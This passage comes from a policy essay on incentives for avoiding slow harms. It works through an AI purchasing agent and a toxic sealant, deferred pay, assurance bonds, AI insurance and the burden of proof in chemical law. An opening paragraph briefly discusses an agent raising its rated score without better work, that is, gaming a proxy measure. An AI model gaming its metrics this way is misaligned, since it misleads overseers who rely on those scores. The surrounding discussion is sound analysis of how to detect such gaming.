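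Monitoring air readings prevents harm only if somebody acts on them. The firm could stop orders and investigate when a reading is bad, without using the reading to score the agent. If it replaced agents that triggered investigations, it would still gradually select for good air readings, just as keeping the agents with the best 90-day ratings can select for dry-week inspections. But if the rewarded measures keep improving while the air readings get worse, the firm can see that the agent has probably found a way to raise its score without doing better work. OpenAI lacked such a separate check when it used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to help decide whether to release it.

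A separate measure can also go out of date. Sigerson and colleagues write that an index built from older experiments can fail as the experiments change, and that validating one requires running at least some long experiments. If an agent's behaviour changes with every update, the firm would have to keep running them.

### An ageing test as an indicator

The firm's best early indicator is a laboratory ageing test, since measurements in the flat on day 90 would show nothing. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. At 60°C above room temperature, they would run 2⁶ = 64 times as fast, and a sample would age twelve years in just under ten weeks.

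A heat-ageing test can be used in place of the later outcome only if heat speeds up the reactions that matter and the sample resembles the sealant in a real wall. The laboratory can check this with older products by ageing fresh samples and comparing the results with measurements from flats where the same product has been in place for twelve years. If the manufacturer's chemist has identified a gas in a memo, the laboratory can look for that gas. Without the memo, it can look for any gas the sample gives off, and may find the danger before anyone has explained it. This is an advantage over simulation, because a real sample reacts even if no chemist has described the reaction.

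The test will still miss a reaction that needs something absent from the laboratory, such as years of contact with a certain paint. A new ingredient could react this way even if the test's results matched later outcomes for older products. The sample would then stay clean for ten weeks, and the firm would order the toxic sealant for every job.

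## Holding back payment until the outcome is known

Evidence that arrives in year twelve is too late to train the agent that ordered the sealant, but expecting it can still influence people today if their money depends on it. *Deferral* means paying an actor only after later evidence about its action arrives. Economists have worked out when deferral makes people more careful, and banks have had to use it since the 2008 financial crisis.

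### When to pay for a hidden choice

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies an actor who makes a single choice that the payer can't see. The careful option takes more effort than the careless one. Results then arrive over time, and the payer can make a bonus depend on them but can't impose a fine. Waiting brings better evidence, but the actor is more impatient than the payer, so a later bonus has to be bigger to be worth the same to the actor.

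The first example in the 2019 working-paper version shows why early bonuses can go wrong. A careless choice succeeds half the time in every period, while a careful one succeeds in period t with probability 1 − ρᵗ, where ρ is between ½ and 1. With ρ = 0.9, the careful choice succeeds less often than the careless one at first and more often later.

| Period | Success rate if careless | Success rate if careful | Average gain from care, if success in that period earns $1,000 |
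|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | −$400 |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | −$229 |
| 6 | 50% | 47% | −$31 |
| 7 | 50% | 52% | $22 |
| 12 | 50% | 72% | $218 |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | $378 |

A bonus for success encourages the actor to be careless if it is tied to any of the first six periods, and to take care if it is tied to a later one. The incentive to take care is weak at period seven and grows stronger in later periods.

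The payer can learn more from the whole record than from one period. The *likelihood ratio* of a record is how many times more probable that record is after a careful choice than after a careless one. A failure in period 1 has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which is mild evidence of care. Since the results are independent, the ratios for separate periods multiply. Six failures in a row have a ratio of about 7, and six failures followed by six successes have a ratio of about 26. The highest ratio any record can reach never falls over time, because the payer could always ignore the new results.

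If a bonus depends on a record with ratio R, a careless actor is R times less likely to earn it than a careful one. The careless actor's expected bonus is therefore smaller by a fraction of 1 − 1/R, which is 44% when R is 1.8 and 96% when R is 26.

A risk-neutral actor cares only about the average amount and doesn't mind if the whole bonus depends on one unlikely record. The payer then does best to reward only the record with the highest ratio, R(t), and to pick the date t that maximises

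e^(−Δr × t) × (1 − 1/R(t))

where Δr is the gap between the actor's discount rate and the payer's. Money paid on any other date would buy less incentive for the same cost, so all of it goes on one date. A second date can help only if the actor has good offers elsewhere, which fix how much the whole package must be worth. The payer then wants enough incentive with as little waiting as possible. If evidence arrives in bursts, an early payment combined with a late one can be cheaper than a single payment in between. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the payer never needs more than two dates.

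In the example, the best date to pay is period 13 if Δr is 1% per period, but period 4 if it is 5%. The best record to reward in period 4 is four failures in a row, which follows a careful choice 35% of the time and a careless one 6% of the time. No real firm could pay for failures, because people would fail on purpose. They can't do this in the model because the actor acts only once. A firm that can reward only success has to wait until at least period 7.

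The period-13 contract is odd too. The record it rewards, six failures followed by seven successes, occurs only about once in 210 careful choices, so the bonus would have to be about 210 times its average value. When the researchers cap the payments or assume the actor dislikes risk, the payer spreads the money over more dates and results and demands stronger evidence for later payments.

The toxic and safe sealants give equally clean air for twelve years, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 during that time. Holding back a purchasing manager's bonus for five years would therefore cost money without giving the manager any incentive to choose the safe one. Holding it back until year thirteen would provide an incentive, but if the manager's discount rate is 10 percentage points a year above the firm's, each dollar the bonus is worth to the manager would cost the firm about $3.67.

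### Bankers' bonuses

Before the 2008 crisis, bankers could collect bonuses on deals whose losses appeared years later. Regulators responded with compulsory deferral of bonuses and with *clawback*, which lets a bank cancel or take back a bonus after bad results. British rules came to require deferral for three to seven years and clawback for seven to ten (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, 2022). In 2017 the rules applied to 1,641 people at Barclays alone.

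In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum deferral to four years for everyone covered, down from seven for some senior managers. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025), which announced the change, cites an internal analysis in which 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. About 30% came to light after the new minimum period, and the true share is probably higher, because the analysis could count only discovered outcomes. The regulators rely on clawback and on freezing bonuses during investigations to deal with these later cases. They also wanted the cut to bring British rules closer to those of other countries.

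Hoffmann and colleagues argue that keeping bankers' bonuses at risk for longer may not make bankers more careful, because shareholders set the terms of their pay. In their model, shareholders expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders, which makes borrowing cheap and risk attractive, so they choose bonuses that encourage too little care. When a rule delays those bonuses, the shareholders can change their size or raise fixed pay and still get whatever behaviour they want. The rule works like a tax on them, and it makes the bank safer only if it adds less to the cost of encouraging care than to the cost of encouraging carelessness.

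A rule requiring a moderate delay in pay reliably makes bankers more careful when they have lucrative offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of a banker's pay, so shareholders who want more care have to get it by paying later. Contracts that encourage care therefore already have long delays, and the rule makes the other contracts more expensive. If bankers have poor alternatives, shareholders can also encourage care with a bigger bonus, and the rule's effect depends on how quickly evidence about the bank's risks arrives.

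A very long delay always backfires in the model, because encouraging more care takes a bigger bonus, and bigger bonuses cost more to delay. In a hypothetical example, a bank can get careless work with a bonus worth $100,000 to the banker and careful work with one worth $300,000. If the delay means the bank must spend $1.50 for each dollar of value to the banker, it adds $50,000 to the cost of the smaller bonus and $150,000 to the cost of the larger one.

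Adding clawback of bonuses changes nothing in this model. Shareholders who must wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long. They can also turn part of the bonus into fixed salary, which current clawback rules don't cover. Clawback helps only if it covers salary as well and the banker has good offers elsewhere. In a summary of the research, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend starting with capital rules, which make shareholders put more of their own money at risk and so give them a reason to want the banker to be careful, with moderate deferral as a supplement.

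In an earlier paper, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015) model a banker who has to both win business and check it carefully. They find that requiring banks to delay bonuses makes bankers more careful when the bonuses for new business are large. A bank that has to delay such a bonus will also make it depend on how the business turns out. When those bonuses are small, requiring a delay tends to make bankers less careful. If this carries over to AI companies, delaying bonuses would work best for staff who earn a lot for launching products quickly.

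These results are theoretical, and they depend on bank shareholders wanting more risk than society does. Deferring pay is much more promising when an employer wants to avoid a late harm but its staff cut corners. In that case, however, the employer has little need for a law requiring deferral.

### Deposits that a company can lose

An *assurance bond* is money that a company deposits before an activity starts and gets back only if no harm appears. The economist Charles Perrings proposed such bonds in 1989 for new activities whose environmental effects nobody could predict. In 1990 Robert Costanza and Perrings set out a fuller scheme, in which the deposit would equal the best current estimate of the largest possible damage and would earn interest. The authority would return part of the deposit whenever evidence showed that the worst case was less severe than estimated, so the company would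 have a reason to pay for research. If harm did occur, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

The best-known use of this approach is in mining. Since 1977, US federal law has required companies to post a bond before they mine coal at the surface. The bond must cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company doesn't. The company can recover up to 60% after it has refilled and reshaped the site. It gets the last part only after new plants have grown and it has remained responsible for them for at least five years, or ten in dry areas. Bonds suit mining well because the damage is predictable, a contractor can price the repair, and an inspector can see whether the company has finished it.

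Pollution from a mine is harder to price. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, it left acid, metal-laden water and a bond of less than $10 million for a clean-up that has cost well over $100 million. Some states also let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without setting money aside. Several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, so their promises were weakest when the states might have needed them.

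A bond large enough to cover the damage can make even a safe product unaffordable. Suppose, as before, that the cheap sealant saves $100 a job and poisoning a flat would cost $20,000. The firm deposits $20,000 for fifteen years in an account that earns 3% a year, while its funds cost it 8%. Even if nothing goes wrong, tying up that money costs the firm about $10,200 in today's terms. To keep this cost below the $100 saving, the bond could be at most just under $200, which would pay for 1% of the damage. Pooling the bonds from many jobs wouldn't help much, since the same sealant would fail in all the flats at about the same time.

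Companies can avoid tying up cash by paying an insurer a yearly fee to guarantee the bond. That works for mines because the insurer can estimate the repair bill. For a new chemical with unknown effects, an insurer would charge a high fee, demand a deposit from the company or refuse.

Slow harms also make it hard to agree when the authority should return the money. After ten years without visible harm, the building firm would say it had proved the sealant safe, although the harm is still two years away. An authority that doesn't know the latency can't refute that claim. It might give in to the firm or keep the money indefinitely, since officials get blamed for returning a bond too early but seldom for holding one too long.

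### Who loses the money when the actor is an AI

Holding back an AI model's reward would only delay the training signal, because the model has no use for money. Deferred payment therefore has to apply to people and companies, such as the engineers who train the agent, the developer that sells it, or the building firm that uses it. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, similarly states that "a model cannot bear legal responsibility" and places that responsibility on the companies behind the model.

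The building firm could hold back part of the developer's fee for each job. At $5 a job, it would have $125,000 after 25,000 jobs, enough to repair about six flats. But if $5 is most of the developer's profit, the developer would have a strong reason to commission an ageing test or train the agent to avoid untested products. If only tenants bear the harm in year twelve, though, neither company has a reason to propose this arrangement, just as shareholders in the banking model don't ask for safer bankers.

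Several recent proposals would put money at stake for AI actions, though most of them deal with harms that appear quickly. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a scheme in which a third party holds a customer's payment to an AI agent service in escrow until someone verifies that the agent has delivered. Escrow protects the fee but not money that the agent handles before anyone can check its work, as in financial trading, so the scheme adds a guarantee to reimburse losses on those tasks. The sealant would pass the delivery check on the first day, and the third party would release the payment twelve years before the outcome was known.

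*Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer to an assurance bond. The company that operates an agent posts a bond and loses money from it when someone verifies harm from an authorised run. The company can lose no more than the bond if the agent stays within its authorised limits, but its liability is unlimited if the agent exceeds them. The cap gives companies a reason to join, but it also means that the size of the bond limits how much of the harm they pay for. The firm authorised its agent to order sealant, so the cap would apply, and a bond set too low would leave the tenants to bear most of the damage.

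### Catastrophe bonds and insurance

A catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk instead of the company's own. Investors deposit a sum and receive high yearly payments, but lose some or all of the deposit if a defined disaster happens. Insurers use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI developers, and companies that score badly on an independent safety index would pay more. It estimates that a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the deposit each year. Five large developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. In the sealant example, covering one building firm's 25,000 flats would use up the whole fund.

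Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Risk Bonds*, under which investors would demand higher returns from developers whose systems seem more harmful or less predictable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) casts doubt on investors' ability to judge these risks, because AI companies know far more about their systems than the market does. Somebody would still have to audit the companies and measure the risk. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive because the deposit must cover the full possible payout from the start.

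*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says the market has not formed yet because nobody has found an acceptable trigger. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe but may have little to do with how much people lost. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. The length of the bond is also a problem for slow harms. Catastrophe bonds typically last three to five years, so investors would have their money back long before the sealant broke down.

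Ordinary insurance already covers some AI harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, unless insurers start excluding AI widely. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that insurers are already pulling back from covering AI.

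The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers. He argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Insurers helped to make boilers safer in this way. Compulsory insurance only works if developers are liable, since a company that would owe nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) also make this point in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

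Weil accepts that insurance premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a catastrophe could leave the insurer unable to pay. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would give frontier developers a reason to watch their rivals by making them share whatever a failed developer couldn't pay, with riskier companies paying more.

Weil also answers the objection that AI changes too fast for long policies, noting that insurers write commercial liability cover one year at a time. One-year policies suit a developer that releases a new model every few months, but they weaken the incentive to prevent slow harms. Many liability policies pay only for claims made during the policy year. An insurer selling such a policy could collect premiums for eleven years, hear rumours about the sealant and decline to renew. It would have reason to care about year twelve when the order is placed only if its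 policy covered all harm from orders placed during the policy year, however late the harm appeared.

### Fifteen years of money at risk

Suppose the building firm and the developer both stand to lose a substantial deposit if flats become toxic within fifteen years. They then have a reason to ask for any memo the manufacturer's chemist has written about the breakdown, to make sure the agent reads it, and to pay for an ageing test if one would reveal the problem. Here the deposit works by making people look for information they could already have had, so a rule requiring the memo or the test might achieve the same thing without tying up money for fifteen years.

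If the sealant breaks down through a reaction that no chemist has described, the deposit can't steer the agent to the safe product, because nobody knows which product is safe. It can still make both companies wary of products that are new or hard to remove from a wall, including some that would have been fine. The deposit would also be available in year twelve to help pay for stripping out the joints, if the contract defines harm broadly enough. If the contract covered only toxic air, the deposit would be returned in full even if the sealant caused skin rashes.

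## Who must prove safety or harm, and how this changes what is studied

Instead of relying on deposits, a law could require an ageing test before anyone sells a new sealant. Whether companies have to run such tests depends on the *burden of proof*, which has three parts:

- *Who must produce the evidence.* It may be the manufacturer, a regulator or the people who were harmed.
- *How strong the evidence must be.* A law may ask for a reasonable suspicion, for proof that harm is more likely than not, or for something stricter.
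- *What happens if there is none.* The product either stays on sale or stays off the market.

For late harms, the rule about what happens when evidence is missing often matters most. Air measurements can't provide evidence against the toxic sealant until year twelve, so the rule determines whether builders can keep buying it until then. The rule also affects how fast evidence arrives, because a manufacturer has no reason to hurry if it can sell its product during testing, but will want results soon if it has to wait for them before selling.

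### When ignorance pays

Suppose a product would earn its maker 100. A safety test costs 5 and has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard that ends sales. A maker that runs the test earns 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 on average.

| Rule | Maker tests | Maker doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove harm | 75 | 100 |
| The maker must show safety first | 75 | 0 |

When the regulator must prove harm, testing loses the maker 25 on average, of which 5 is the price of the test and 20 comes from the risk of a bad result. Even if the government paid for the test, the maker would earn 80 on average by running it and 100 by refusing. When the maker must show safety first, it has to test to earn anything.

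Testing a product before selling it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a product would earn 100, has a 20% chance of being hazardous, and costs 5 to test. If a hazardous product would do H of harm to other people, selling it untested is worth 100 − 0.2H on average, counting both the profit and the harm. Testing it and selling it only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, so testing is better when H is more than 125. A maker that expected to pay for the harm would make the same choice, but it may not expect to pay if the harm takes decades to appear. Requiring proof of safety can also keep good products off the market. If a product with the same risk and test cost would earn only 6, testing it would bring in 0.8 × 6 − 5 = −0.2 on average, so its maker would drop it even though it is probably safe.

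The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts had made ignorance profitable for manufacturers. Victims need research linking a product to their injury before they can sue over a slow harm, and they can seldom pay for it themselves. A manufacturer that does no research is therefore usually safe from lawsuits, while one that investigates may supply the evidence against itself. Courts made victims resolve both the questions that science can't answer, such as exactly how a result in rats carries over to people, and what Wagner calls "preventable" uncertainty, which remains only because nobody has paid for the tests.

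Wagner's main evidence that companies avoid testing comes from a 1984 US National Research Council study, which estimated how much anyone knew about the toxicity of different kinds of chemicals.

| Kind of chemical | No toxicity data | Enough data for a complete health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% | 10% |
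| Food additives | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 2% |
| Other industrial chemicals | 76–82% | 0% |

Drugs and pesticides, which generally needed approval before sale, had the most data. The approval requirement may not explain the whole gap, since drugs and pesticides are also meant to affect living things, which gives people more reason to study them. But among industrial chemicals, those sold in large volumes had no more data than the rest, though they should have had more if companies had been testing where the most people were at risk.

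Basic screening needed only one or two tests, but a full study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the 1990s. Customers seldom reward a company for testing, because most assume products are safe anyway. Rivals that sell the same chemical can also use the results for free, and managers may have changed jobs before any harm appears. Wagner acknowledges that the argument is weaker for immediate harms and for very rare diseases linked to one product, such as the cancer caused by DES, because victims can more easily trace these to their cause.

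*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) extends the argument to environmental law, which excuses most companies from studying the effects of what they do. A company that volunteers bad news is more likely to be fined or restricted than thanked. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) adds that some corporations find it cheaper to control the research on a harmful activity than to stop it. An AI developer that follows its users for ten years would take a similar risk, because it might create the only evidence that its product harms them.

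### What the makers of PFAS knew

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals, many of which repel water and grease and hardly break down in nature. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The company's toxicologists found enlarged livers in rats in 1961. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats, and DuPont then found eye defects in two babies born to workers at the plant. Two cases were too few to establish a cause but were a good reason for a larger study. In 1984 DuPont detected PFOA in local tap water.

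The public and regulators knew little of this until a farmer near the plant sued over his dying cattle. His lawyer obtained the company's documents and sent them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2001. Four years later, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld information about the risks.

DuPont and 3M did run tests, so they weren't ignorant in the way Wagner's 1997 article predicts. But almost nobody else had the results. American law already required companies to report evidence of a substantial risk, but that duty covers only what a company has found out. If DuPont had never tested PFOA on rats, it would have had nothing to report. A reporting duty can therefore make ignorance more attractive unless the law also requires companies to investigate.

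Large-scale evidence about people came from a legal settlement in which DuPont agreed to pay for a health study near the plant. About 69,000 residents took part. By 2012, 51 years after the first results in rats, three independent epidemiologists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### American chemical law since 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without any evidence that they were safe. Before the EPA could require tests on one of them, it had to write a regulation and usually show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard without test results. The maker of a new chemical had to give 90 days' notice and could start selling if the EPA did nothing. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,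 reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court did not doubt that asbestos was dangerous, but it ruled that the EPA had failed to give substantial evidence that a ban was the least burdensome way to make the risk acceptable. To show this, the EPA would have had to compare the ban with milder measures.

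The court also objected to how the EPA had valued late harms. The agency had discounted each prevented cancer from the date of exposure to asbestos, but the judges wanted it to discount from the date of injury. At 3% a year, that change makes a mesothelioma that would appear 40 years after exposure count for 31% as much. However, the court faulted the EPA for not estimating how many lives a ban would save after its first thirteen years, which would have strengthened the case for the ban.

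The EPA didn't complete another restriction on an existing chemical under this part of the law until 2019. In 2016 Congress had removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction and let the EPA order tests without first writing a regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains that the 2016 law also requires the EPA to review existing chemicals and restrict those that pose too great a risk.

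The reform changed what happens to a new chemical when evidence is missing. According to a Fifth Circuit (2024) opinion, the EPA can make three findings about a new chemical: it poses an unreasonable risk, it probably doesn't, or there is too little evidence to judge. In the last case, the EPA must limit or block the chemical until more evidence arrives. But an existing chemical with too little evidence stays on sale.

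By the end of 2024, the EPA had restricted ten chemicals under the new law, including asbestos again. But the DC Circuit ruled that the EPA needs "substantial evidence" even to order a company to run a test, according to Borst's *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* (2024). The court also refused to count the parts of the EPA's record that weren't public, according to JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* (2024). This partly restores the old difficulty, because the EPA again needs good evidence before it can require a company to produce more.

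### The East Fork decision

Methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers and adhesives, can kill people quickly and can cause cancer. In 2024 the EPA banned 40 of its 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the whole rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*.

*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes two of the court's main objections. First, the EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, while the court read the law as requiring a separate judgement about each use. Second, the EPA had assumed that workers don't wear protective equipment, and the court found no substantial evidence for this. The judges also questioned why the EPA needed an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million when the existing workplace limit was 25.

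In 2020, the EPA evaluated the uses of methylene chloride separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). That supports the court's point that some uses may be safe enough to leave alone. But it also suggests that most of the 40 banned uses were dangerous, and all of them became legal again when the court struck down the rule. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, complains that the ruling sent the EPA back to the start after twelve years of work.

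If other courts agree, restricting a chemical with dozens of uses could require dozens of separate cases, each with its own evidence about exposure and equipment. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects far-reaching effects on how the EPA applies the law. However, the arguments on the EPA's side were weaker than they might have been, because the agency had told the court in May 2025 that it would stop defending two of its positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025).

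A decision not to act can also fail for lack of substantial evidence. In *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA*, another federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the EPA lacked such evidence for its decision not to further regulate a flame retardant in recycled goods, waste and sewage sludge.

Other laws require less proof of harm. The US law on cleaning up polluted sites covers substances that "may present substantial danger" when released into the environment. In August 2026 a court upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and a related chemical under that law, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous* (2026). The evidence against PFOA was strong by then, so the EPA might have won under a stricter standard too.

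In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit left the EPA's new asbestos ban in place without deciding whether it was justified. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the court ruled that none of the challengers had shown that the rule injured them. Some were companies that wanted a weaker ban, and others were firefighters and health groups who wanted a stronger one and cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate. The court said the firefighters' claim of increased risk was conjecture. Because the disease takes about 40 years to appear, exposed people can't easily challenge a weak rule until they are ill, when a stronger rule would come too late for them.

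### The Senate bill

In February 2026, Republicans on a Senate committee released a draft bill to amend TSCA again. E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* reports that the bill mainly concerns new chemicals, whose reviews have faced long delays. The committee argued that uncertain and costly reviews discourage companies from developing new chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Critics quoted in The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) replied that the bill would rush dangerous chemicals onto the market.

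The draft also contains a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating a risk, according to Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026). Its effect would depend on whether the threshold applies to the harm itself or to the existence of a risk. Suppose a sealant saves $100 a job but has a 10% chance of poisoning the flat, which would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, twenty times the saving. The regulator can't restrict the sealant if it has to show that poisoning is more likely than not, but it can if it only has to show that a 10% risk probably exists.

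Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) writes that the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees companies pay for chemical reviews, but will probably not make larger changes to the law.

### Registration in Europe and warnings in California

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007. It requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply safety information before selling it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The law covers old chemicals as well as new ones, though companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old ones. By that deadline they had registered 21,551 substances.

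A company can register a substance without running a new test if it argues from data on similar substances. The EU's chemicals agency has found important gaps in many of the registrations it has checked. REACH requires more tests for substances sold in larger volumes, but even above 1,000 tonnes a year, it doesn't automatically require a long-term cancer study. So although REACH has produced much more information than TSCA did, it has produced less about slow harms than one would expect from the number of registrations.

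REACH moves only part of the burden of proof to companies. To restrict a registered substance, authorities generally have to show that its risk is unacceptable. The list of restrictions now has about 70 entries, some of them older than REACH. For another 59 substances, the law reverses this burden, and a company that wants to keep using one must apply for permission and justify the use.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people they expose to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 chemicals. A business must give the warning unless it can show that the exposure is low enough. For cancer, that usually means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

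This gave companies a reason to want official limits, because with a clear limit they know when they can leave off the warning. David Roe, an environmental lawyer who helped write the law, observed that California set limits for more chemicals in the first year than the federal government had under TSCA in twelve years. But a chemical that nobody has studied is unlikely to be listed, and businesses don't have to warn about unlisted chemicals. Proposition 65 therefore encourages research on how much of a known hazard is safe, but gives companies little reason to look for new ones.

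| Law | Who must produce evidence | If there is none | Substances tested or assessed | Substances restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | The EPA | Stays on sale | Tests required on fewer than 200 of 62,000 by 2005 | 5 chemicals or groups by 2005 |
| TSCA, existing chemicals, since 2016 | The EPA, which can order tests | Stays on sale | 10 in the first round of risk evaluations | 10 by 2024, one of which a court overturned in 2026 |
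| REACH | The maker or importer | Stays off the market | 21,551 registered by 2018 | About 70 restrictions, and 59 substances that need permission |
| Proposition 65 | The state for the list, then the business for each exposure | No warning | No general testing duty | None banned, about 900 that may need warnings |

These figures show how strongly the rule about missing evidence affects how much information companies submit. They can't establish which law has prevented the most illness, because a restriction may cover one minor use or an entire family of chemicals, and companies sometimes drop a chemical before any government acts.

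### Companies that test their own products

A company that must test before it can sell will want its product to pass. In the earlier example, suppose the maker can choose a weaker test that finds only a quarter of hazards. The chance that the test ends sales falls from 20% to 5%, and the maker's average earnings rise from 75 to 90. A pass is then very weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance that the product is hazardous only from 20% to about 16%.

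In 1976 US investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large laboratory that companies paid to test drugs and pesticides, had faked some of its results. Bias can also be subtler. The European Environment Agency reports that for decades after leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, almost all the research on its safety came from the industry or from researchers it paid. These researchers described the lead levels in people's bodies as normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that the levels were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Beryllium producers hired consultants to dispute evidence that permitted exposures were causing lung disease. When their argument was no longer believable, the producers found a new reason to delay a stricter limit.

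These cases are a reason to control how companies test. Leaving the burden of proof with the regulator wouldn't necessarily prevent such cases, since the makers of leaded petrol and beryllium influenced the research even though they didn't have to show safety before selling. A law can make the company pay for tests while a regulator chooses the laboratory and the method. It can also require laboratories to keep their raw data for inspectors, as the United States did after the Industrial Bio-Test scandal. The government could run the tests itself, but taxpayers would then pay for them and companies would have less reason to drop doubtful products early.

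### People harmed by waiting

Delaying a useful product also harms people. Early approval of cancer drugs gave American patients an estimated 76,000 years of life, as described earlier, and a stricter rule would have lost some of those years. These losses are easy to overlook because a patient who dies without a new drug seldom knows it could have helped.

In the sealant example, the case for testing first depends heavily on how long the test takes. By the earlier figures for 1,000 flats, the usual sealant leads to 36 illnesses, and the new one to 24 if it is safe or 74 if it turns toxic. The firm does 40 jobs a week, so during a ten-week ageing test 400 flats get the usual sealant instead of the new one, which causes about 5 extra illnesses if the new one is safe. If it is toxic and the test detects this, the firm avoids about 950 illnesses over twelve years. Testing is therefore worthwhile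 if the chance that the new sealant is toxic is above about 0.5%.

If the product is safe, waiting twelve years to see what happens in other buildings would cause about 300 extra illnesses, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of toxicity is above 24%. A rule that requires a good short test is much easier to defend than one that requires proof of long-term safety.

### The precautionary principle

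The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should sometimes act against a possible harm before they have firm evidence of it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but it doesn't state who must prove what. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and wanted those who propose an activity to carry the burden of proof.

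The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early 2000s that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. A builder who refuses a new sealant has to keep using the old one, with its leaks and mould. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones.

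This is a good objection to a principle that tells people to avoid all serious risks. It has less force against a burden of proof, which assigns one side the job of producing evidence and sets which option applies in the meantime, so it doesn't forbid every option. A regulator can keep the old sealant on sale for ten weeks during a test without claiming that it is safe. The objection still applies if old products never face the same scrutiny. TSCA's 2016 reform requires a finding about a new solvent before it can be sold but leaves an untested old one on the market, which may keep people using the more dangerous of the two. Sunstein accepts some precautions, particularly against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

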